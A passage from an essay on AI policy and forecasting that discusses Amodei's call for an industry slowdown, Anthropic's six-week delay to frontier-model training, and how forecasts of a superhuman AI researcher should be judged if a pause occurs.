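In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down to try to gain an extra year or two. Observer quotes him as writing that progress would still seem fast and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Two months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI.

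According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the rules in place are mostly the companies' own triggers.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic said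 it had crossed the threshold, but the plans for crossing it did not require a delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted one.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in this industry because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But it is short compared with the time the work takes. In the example of the 18-month safeguard, six weeks would reduce the shortfall from twelve months to ten and a half.

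Amodei also put Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. This supports opponents of a longer slowdown, because American companies could lose their lead if they slowed down alone for a year or two. He and the AI Futures Project both want more than one company to slow down. If the project is right that China could probably steal what it needed to build a SAR, racing ahead wouldn't protect the lead either. The argument therefore depends less on the exact year than on whether China would agree to slow down and whether American companies can keep their secrets.

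### If a slowdown makes the forecast miss

If these calls succeed and no SAR arrives in 2027, some people will wrongly say that the forecasters were mistaken. The forecast applied only if nobody slowed development by much. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that an infection will get worse without antibiotics isn't wrong when the patient takes them and recovers.

For example, a forecaster might give a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance of a SAR in 2027 is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. If there is a slowdown and no SAR, that counts in favor of the 10% estimate but doesn't test the 60% estimate. If there is no slowdown and no SAR, that counts against the 60% estimate.

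The 45% is close to Mowshowitz's unconditional estimate of a little under 50%. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 60% and the 10%, because the 45% already includes a guess about what legislators will do.

A condition like this can also be used to excuse a wrong forecast. Lifland and colleagues excluded a "substantial" slowdown, and it isn't clear how much that covers. Anthropic's six weeks could explain a SAR that arrives in February 2028 instead of December 2027, but not one that still hasn't arrived in 2030. A pause should move the date by roughly its own length, or by less if researchers keep having ideas and companies keep buying chips during it. A pause also can't excuse a forecast that was wrong before the pause began, as it would be if AI's contribution to research stopped growing in January 2027 and the pause started in April.

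If a warning leads to a pause, no SAR arrives whether the warning was sound or a false alarm, so evaluators can't tell from the outcome whether the pause was necessary. They could learn something by testing the systems that existed when the pause began. If those systems could already choose good experiments as well as a typical researcher, the warning was probably sound.

Forecasts can also make the event happen sooner. Anthropic told investors that AI was accelerating its research, and it will spend much of the money it raises on building better AI. A government that believes a SAR is a year away might slow its companies down, or tell them to hurry so that another country doesn't get there first.

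Forecasters could make it possible to judge their forecasts later by writing down now which slowdowns would count as substantial and how many months each would add to their predicted date.
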